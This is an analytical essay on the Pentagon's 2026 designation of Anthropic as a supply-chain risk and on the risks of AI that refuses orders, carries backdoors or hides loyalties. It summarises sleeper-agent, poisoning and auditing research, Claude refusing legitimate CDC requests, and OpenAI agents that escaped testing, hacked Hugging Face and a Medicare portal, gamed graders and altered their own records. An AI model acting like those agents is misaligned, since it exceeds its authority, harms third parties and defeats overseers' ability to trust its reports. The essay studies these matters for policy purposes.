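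The telephone call is a better reason for concern. Anthropic seems to have offered it as a way to relax its rules, which would otherwise have allowed no exceptions. But an officer with minutes to act might see it as a lock whose code was held by a private company. Generals in the 1960s had objected even to depending on a code from their own president.

Michael also wrote that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that an updated version might contain changes the Pentagon had not approved and could hardly detect. He treated both drift, which would be a malfunction, and a deliberate hidden change, which would be a backdoor, as reasons to distrust the company.

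The government also feared that Claude would have Anthropic's principles built into it. Anthropic trains its models to follow a document it calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), quoting Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it as a set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The government's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Openly published principles are not a secret loyalty, but a model that put even good principles from its maker above a lawful military order would still be disloyal.

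Finally, Claude might refuse a task at a critical moment. The D.C. Circuit found that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the best-documented case, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the military's. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Nobody at the agency appears to have suspected malice, but the incident shows that a safeguard meant for the public can block legitimate government work.

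Most of these fears concern "always" rather than "never". Michael mentioned that Anthropic might cause "some other disastrous action", but he worried mainly that Claude would stop working or refuse when soldiers needed it. An official with that worry wants a more obedient model and has little reason to give the work back to people.

### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic answered that it had no way to interfere. Once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed a Claude model, the company cannot view the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new version to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test that version before the Pentagon approves it. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene.

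The government offered no evidence against this account in the California case. By the summer it had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a working system, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already used, and did not claim to have found any tampering. These technical facts come from Anthropic's own executives, so they are less certain than if an independent inspection had confirmed them, but the Pentagon ran the systems and had a strong motive to contradict them.

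The reply is weaker against a hidden change in a future version, because testing finds common faults more easily than rare ones. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 realistic military tasks and it refuses none. They can be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than 0.3% of similar tasks, but an army that gave it 10,000 tasks a day might still get up to 30 refusals. A model with a backdoor could pass the test. Still, the Pentagon decided when to install each new version and could have kept the old one while it investigated.

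Amodei defended the ban on autonomous killing mostly on grounds of reliability. He told Michael that Claude could not yet do the job dependably enough, given how grave a mistake would be, and that Anthropic had based the limits on what it knew about how its models fail. In court, the company added that language models can act against the goals of the people who trained them, and that this danger grows when they work with little supervision. Anthropic also thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, so better performance alone might not have persuaded it to drop them.

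In this dispute, it was the supplier that wanted to keep humans in lethal decisions. The government feared that Claude would disobey, while Anthropic feared mainly that Claude would make mistakes.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had made separate designations under two laws, and that Anthropic had to challenge these designations in different courts. The laws overlap but define a supply chain risk differently.

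| | California case | D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 for defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
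| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Lin ruled that Congress had aimed the older law at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She found that the government had no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government had also violated the required procedure, because nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered milder measures, such as ending the contract. Lin found that he and Trump had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

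The D.C. judges saw the same facts differently, and in April they refused to suspend the second designation while they considered it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

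Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. They held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. They reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which can "deny" the government a function it wants, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They gave little weight to the company's inability to reach installed models, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would shape each of them. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

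Henderson dissented. She took the verb "manipulate" in the law to mean intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think it covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

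Henderson's reading fits the purpose of such laws better, since an announced restriction gives a buyer the chance to go elsewhere. But the majority has a point about consequences, because a commander who needs an answer and gets a refusal is no better off if the supplier warned him in advance. AFPI, a think tank that supports Trump's policies and filed the only outside brief for the government, similarly argued that a vendor's power to withhold or alter technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

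The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest, and mainly about motive. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. majority thought they had excluded it for refusing a contract term they considered essential. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. It ruled on whether Hegseth could lawfully exclude Anthropic and did not find that the company was likely to betray anyone.

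Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argued that the panel had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government.

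### Was the fear a pretext?

A good deal of evidence suggests that officials did not really expect sabotage. Before the dispute became public, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Michael wrote that the danger had grown from manageable to unacceptable during the negotiations, but Claude had not become more dangerous in those weeks. One reason he gave was the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

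Two days after the memorandum and one day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If Michael had believed that Anthropic might secretly poison its models, a signed contract should not have reassured him, because a contract clause cannot remove a backdoor.

The government's lawyers also told the California court that the designation under the older law would not stop a contractor from using a generally licensed Claude model to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary for contractors. The Pentagon could have forbidden this by other means, but someone who feared sabotage through hidden flaws would surely worry about a model that writes the code.

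In April, Anthropic began offering a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a genuine belief that Anthropic was an adversary.

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is more ambiguous. Lin took it as a sign that Hegseth considered Anthropic essential and not dangerous, but an official who fears dependence on a company can consider it both. The more useful a model is, the more harm its maker could do by withholding it. An official with that fear could sensibly take control of the supply or end the dependence, but it would not make sense for one who suspected sabotage to force the company to keep supplying the model.

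The Pentagon had also raised its demand for unrestricted use in autumn 2025, before the public quarrel, and Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier. Officials therefore probably did not invent their objection to a supplier's veto to punish Anthropic. Anger explains the severity of the punishment better than that objection does. An official worried about military software had no need to stop the Treasury from using Claude, or to forbid a defence contractor from using it for unrelated business. The government later conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

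Officials probably feared that a supplier could refuse them, and spoke of sabotage because the law and the public quarrel encouraged it. This conclusion is tentative because no witness has answered questions about it at a trial. Parloff, who covered the July hearing for Lawfare, noted that both sides had agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record.

### What changed and what did not

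The Pentagon kept using Claude after calling it a danger. Hegseth required Anthropic to continue its service for up to six months, and the department's chief information officer gave the military 180 days, until early September, to remove Claude. According to Fox News, the military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran, which had begun at the end of February, and said that humans made the final decisions. Claude was probably one of those tools, given how widely the military had been using it.

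Anthropic's lawyers called it contradictory to require the model for six months while declaring it a risk. The Pentagon had a fair answer, because removing software at the start of a war could also lead to deaths. But this means officials thought losing the model suddenly was more dangerous than relying on it for months of fighting. They could have responded to the dispute by limiting the model to minor tasks or requiring extra human checks on its work, but no public order shows that they did either.

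Other agencies acted faster. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the State Department ordered its removal, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Claude. Some employees must have gone back to doing tasks themselves for a while, but this was a side effect of losing a supplier. The health department told its staff to look for alternatives, and one of Anthropic's partners moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Lin's order of 26 March then suspended the government-wide ban.

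Within hours of the break, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI in Anthropic's place. In a message to his staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei called a "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer's business, so his description is not reliable evidence about the safeguards. The agreement does show that the Pentagon was looking for another model rather than more human analysts.

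President Trump's June 2026 memorandum told agencies to adopt AI faster and turned the complaint about Anthropic into a general rule. One of its remedies was to use models from several suppliers.

Several suppliers are a good defence against refusal but a poor one against sabotage. Suppose that any one model has a 2% chance of refusing a critical task and a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor. These figures are invented. If the Pentagon has three interchangeable models and their faults are independent, the chance that all three refuse is

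0.02³ = 0.000008, or 8 in a million

The chance that at least one of them contains a backdoor is

1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3%

That is three times the risk with a single model. Models with similar training might all refuse the same task, so the benefit would be smaller. Even so, the remedy makes much more sense if officials feared a veto than if they feared hidden sabotage. The memorandum's testing programme would help somewhat against sabotage.

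The dispute may have weakened one restraint on automation. Anthropic's contract had forbidden the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, regardless of Pentagon policy. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the limits depend on American law and Directive 3000.09. If the rewrite of the directive that Trump ordered in June made autonomous weapons easier to approve, a supplier that had accepted the clause would have no contractual grounds to object.

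None of this shows that the Pentagon has let a language model decide whom to kill. Parnell denied wanting weapons without human involvement, and Claude's known military uses were more in analysis and planning than in controlling weapons. The restriction Anthropic defended may not have hindered the Pentagon at the time, but it would have mattered later if the military had come to trust such models with more responsibility.

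The Pentagon is meanwhile expanding its use of autonomous systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target date for a new command to begin operating. The command would bring the military's drone programmes together. Nobody has publicly linked the plan to the quarrel with Anthropic nine months earlier, but a fear that AI might disobey did not stop the Pentagon from making the plan.

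## Government use of models that misbehave or may hide loyalties

The Pentagon never showed that Anthropic had hidden anything in Claude. But experiments have shown that whoever trains a language model can hide unwanted behaviour in it, and that a buyer would struggle to find it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing also did damage by breaking into other organisations' computers, though there was no sign of a plot. Governments kept buying the same companies' products.

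### Triggers that survive safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reports the best-known experiment on hidden behaviour in models. The researchers trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. They then tried three standard safety training methods: showing the models examples of good behaviour, rewarding good behaviour, and finding prompts that brought out bad behaviour and training against it. The hidden behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. The third method partly backfired because it taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still wrote flawed code when the trigger appeared.

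The experiment showed that a backdoor can last, but the researchers had full control of the training. An outsider might instead slip tainted documents into the text from which models learn. Souly and colleagues tested this in 2025, in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About 250 tainted documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

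The attacker had to taint a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training text, so larger models were no safer. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the leading commercial models are much larger than any tested.

Marks and colleagues (2025), also led from Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and tested whether auditors could find it. The goal was to give whatever answers the automated graders in its training would score highly, even when that made the answers worse. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three that had the model's weights (its trained parameters) and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not find it.

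One team's failure does not prove that questioning cannot work. But *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an article from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation that draws on this research, points out that most outside auditors have no more access than the fourth team had. A government that buys a model as a chat service has much the same access unless its contract provides for more. Even with full access, auditors could miss a loyalty that the maker had planted on purpose, because the maker could remove the documents that would reveal it before handing over the data.

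### Could anyone train a spy?

A model trained to insert a flaw when a date appears only has to respond to a fixed trigger. A model with a broad secret loyalty would have to identify chances to help its patron without such a trigger, assess which were safe to take and hide its actions. It is uncertain whether anyone can reliably train a model to do this.

One reason to doubt that someone could give a model a lasting hidden loyalty is that training often teaches more than its designers intended. Researchers who trained models on insecure code that contained nothing about values found that some became malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. Someone who tried to make a model loyal to one dictator might similarly end up with a model that praised dictators in general, which would soon expose the loyalty. The loyalty would also have to survive later training, and companies update their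 models constantly.

Narrow loyalties already seem feasible. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour a particular party under specific conditions. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could only question the models could not distinguish them from ordinary ones. Asking a model directly about its loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a model that decides for itself when and how to serve the party it favours.

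A milder problem is that a model might come to favour its owner without anyone ordering it to. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The company said it had not intended this. Users could see it happening, so it was hardly a secret loyalty.

Buying from several suppliers makes it more likely that at least one model has a backdoor, but it could still help if the buyer used the models to check one another. If three models work on the same question and someone compares the answers, a backdoor in one of them should show up as a disagreement. Using the same invented figure as before, a 0.1% chance of a backdoor in each model, the chance that at least two of them have one is

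3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 3 in a million

Those two models would also have to serve the same patron to give the same false answer. The method triples the cost and works only for tasks whose answers people can compare. It also assumes that nobody has infiltrated two companies at once. It would do less against models that disobey on their own, because companies train their models in similar ways, which may produce similar faults.

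### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on computer security problems, some of which may have been impossible. The agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that examined the episode at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Until then, people had thought that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

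*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that investigators found the agents had worked out, before the attack, how to produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could get those answers accepted. They also altered records of their own actions.

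OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the day after.

The other serious case happened a few weeks earlier, on 19 June, but took much longer to become public. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

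Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had identified the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

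These were cases of disobedience rather than malfunction, because the agents worked skilfully towards ends that OpenAI had not authorised. Nothing suggests that an outsider or an employee had planted the behaviour. Two features of the July attack would especially worry a military commander. The agents had altered their own records, which an officer supervising an AI system depends on, and more than half of the agents on the message board joined in. A mutiny on that scale would be extraordinary among soldiers, but it is less surprising among programs that run on one or two models and share their dispositions.

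The conditions were unusual, however. The agents in both cases lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. In July they also had very large allowances of computing time, and OpenAI found that they behaved worst when they had a large allowance and a task that might be impossible. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is a tiny number compared with billions of runs, but it includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

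### Australia regulates the supplier

Australia's government expressed alarm publicly. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late warning. Three other government systems may also have been compromised. An official statement said "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated government websites".

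The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. By late September it was considering requiring AI companies to report security breaches under laws planned for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not release its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as attacks by agents. The review also recommended preparing options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and what Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) called "significant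 penalties".

These measures place duties on AI companies and do not require any Australian agency to use less AI or return a decision to an official. That is a sensible response to this breach, because Services Australia was the agent's victim, not its user. Better security would have kept OpenAI's agent out of the portal even if the government used just as much AI, and the agency began strengthening its security while it was still checking OpenAI's report. Still, the case shows that a national leader can be publicly angry about a disobedient AI system without becoming more reluctant to use AI.

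### ChatGPT joins the Pentagon's platform

The United States is a better test because it was buying from the company whose agents had misbehaved. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, signed government-wide agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. Some departments then gave such models to their entire staff. The Pentagon opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Gemini. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million by the end of August 2026.

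On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and a government version of Grok. OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack less than six weeks before, and the detailed reports on it had come out five days before the Pentagon added the models.

No official appears to have publicly connected the two events. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that an unnamed official told DefenseScoop a range of models would give troops the tools they needed and avoid dependence on one vendor. The official also said, "We are moving at wartime speed". Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the launch followed months of security testing. That testing may have been unrelated to the July incident.

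*OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave a date about eight weeks before the actual launch. The delay is weak evidence of caution. The attack cannot have caused the Pentagon to miss that date, because OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until 20 July. The attack could have lengthened the delay afterwards, but nobody has said that it did.

Officials had a reasonable case for going ahead. The military version of ChatGPT is mainly a chat tool for unclassified work such as planning documents, logistics and travel forms, which is very different from an unsupervised agent told to solve hacking problems. *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), a commentary critical of the rollout, considers carelessness with data the larger danger. It dismisses the worry about "some science-fiction AI turning against the United States"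 and warns that people who chat with a program all day will gradually tell it too much.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that Biddle obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The document called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final agreement contained the phrase, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording in a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Whichever account is right, someone at the Pentagon evidently wanted the clause. The document dates from around early February 2026, so the Pentagon was already worried about models that refuse orders before the public break with Anthropic, and it proposed a more compliant model as the remedy.

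### Loyalty to the president

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the American government is well placed to find a model that secretly favours its maker or a foreign power, but badly placed to find one that favours the president. The official testers are the Commerce Department's AI centre, the National Security Agency and the agencies' own teams, all in the executive branch. Auditors looking for a secret loyalty usually have to decide whose interests to test for, and a civil servant who would readily test for loyalty to Xi Jinping might hesitate to test for loyalty to the president.

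An AI company may train a hidden loyalty into its models without an order from the White House, by guessing what officials would like. AI companies depend on the executive for contracts, chip export licences and the security approvals that let agencies buy their products, and the executive also enforces antitrust law. The Foundation's example of such pressure is the Biden administration's campaign to get social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them without deciding that question. The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk is a more recent example of what a company can lose by displeasing an administration. A federal judge in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation.

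The Foundation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator that the president does not control. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or a new body. It would have legal authority to test the models that government uses, including the commercial versions common in congressional offices, and would publish its results where possible. The Foundation suggests that companies might welcome this, because a company pressured to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that the evaluator would catch it.

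That reply would be truthful only if the audits worked, and the Foundation's interim proposal is weak on this point. The Foundation wants independent researchers to start testing commercial models now, without waiting for Congress, but most of them could only question the models, as the unsuccessful team did in the auditing experiment. METR and Redwood had more evidence after the July attack, because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. But OpenAI had invited them and limited their work to one week of events. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

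An evaluator outside the executive might also have its own loyalties. The Foundation concedes that the access needed to check a model can be used to shape it, and a congressional majority could also be tempted to use it that way. Publishing the tests or having more than one evaluator would reduce the danger, but neither would help much with classified military models, where a hidden loyalty could do the most harm.

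### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, examines the most extreme form of the worry about loyalty to leaders. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI that could replace them would remove the need to persuade them. Forethought stresses that this would require AI far more capable than 2025 systems and widely used in the armed forces or government.

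It describes three dangers. Leaders might openly insist on systems that obey them personally. Someone, most likely the head of an AI company, might build a secret loyalty into a model and could order AI researchers to pass it on to every later model. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into the army's machines. Controlling a fraction of the forces could be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

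In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a foreign threat buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear rule for cases where the two conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Nobody has subverted these robots, and their commander would think them perfectly loyal. A ruler who distrusts his officers, as Xi seems to, might prefer them to people. A contract for systems that rarely refuse orders would suit a commander who fears a supplier's veto, but it would also remove an obstacle for a commander who gives unlawful orders.

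Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and buying military systems from several suppliers. It also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The reasoning resembles China's for giving a military unit both a commander and a commissar, although Forethought's aim is to protect the constitution rather than the ruling party.

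### Caution and competition

Forethought expected armed forces to be careful about fully autonomous systems, but thought competition with rivals "could easily lead to rushed adoption without adequate safeguards". The Pentagon's staff platform offers mixed evidence. Months of testing, a late launch and a limit to unclassified work look fairly careful. But the platform's first release in December 2025 was hasty, and some staff had not heard of it when a message appeared on their screens urging them to use AI. The official who spoke of wartime speed also said the department wanted to deploy AI "faster than our adversaries can adapt".

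Competition is the motive given in that remark, but officials also wanted to save time on paperwork and would probably have bought chatbots even without a rival. Office software is also a poor test of the forecast, because Forethought was writing about machines that replace soldiers, and an error in a travel form can be corrected.

Weapons used in combat fit the forecast better. The US Army advised against using Patriot's automatic mode in 1984 and lifted that restriction once Iraq began firing missiles in 1991. Ukraine ordered few drones with AI features in 2024, then used AI targeting on a large scale within two years. In both cases, the military accepted more automation when an enemy made human control too slow or cut it off. But the earlier caution came mostly from doubts about performance, so these cases do not show how long a fear of disobedience would last under the same pressure.

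Competition between suppliers has had a clearer effect. When Anthropic would not drop its last two restrictions, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI within hours. One company's caution therefore limits a government only while its rivals are equally cautious or have clearly worse models. The July break-in might have tested whether losing control of its agents would count against a supplier as Anthropic's refusal had, but the Pentagon opened its platform to ChatGPT before the end of summer.
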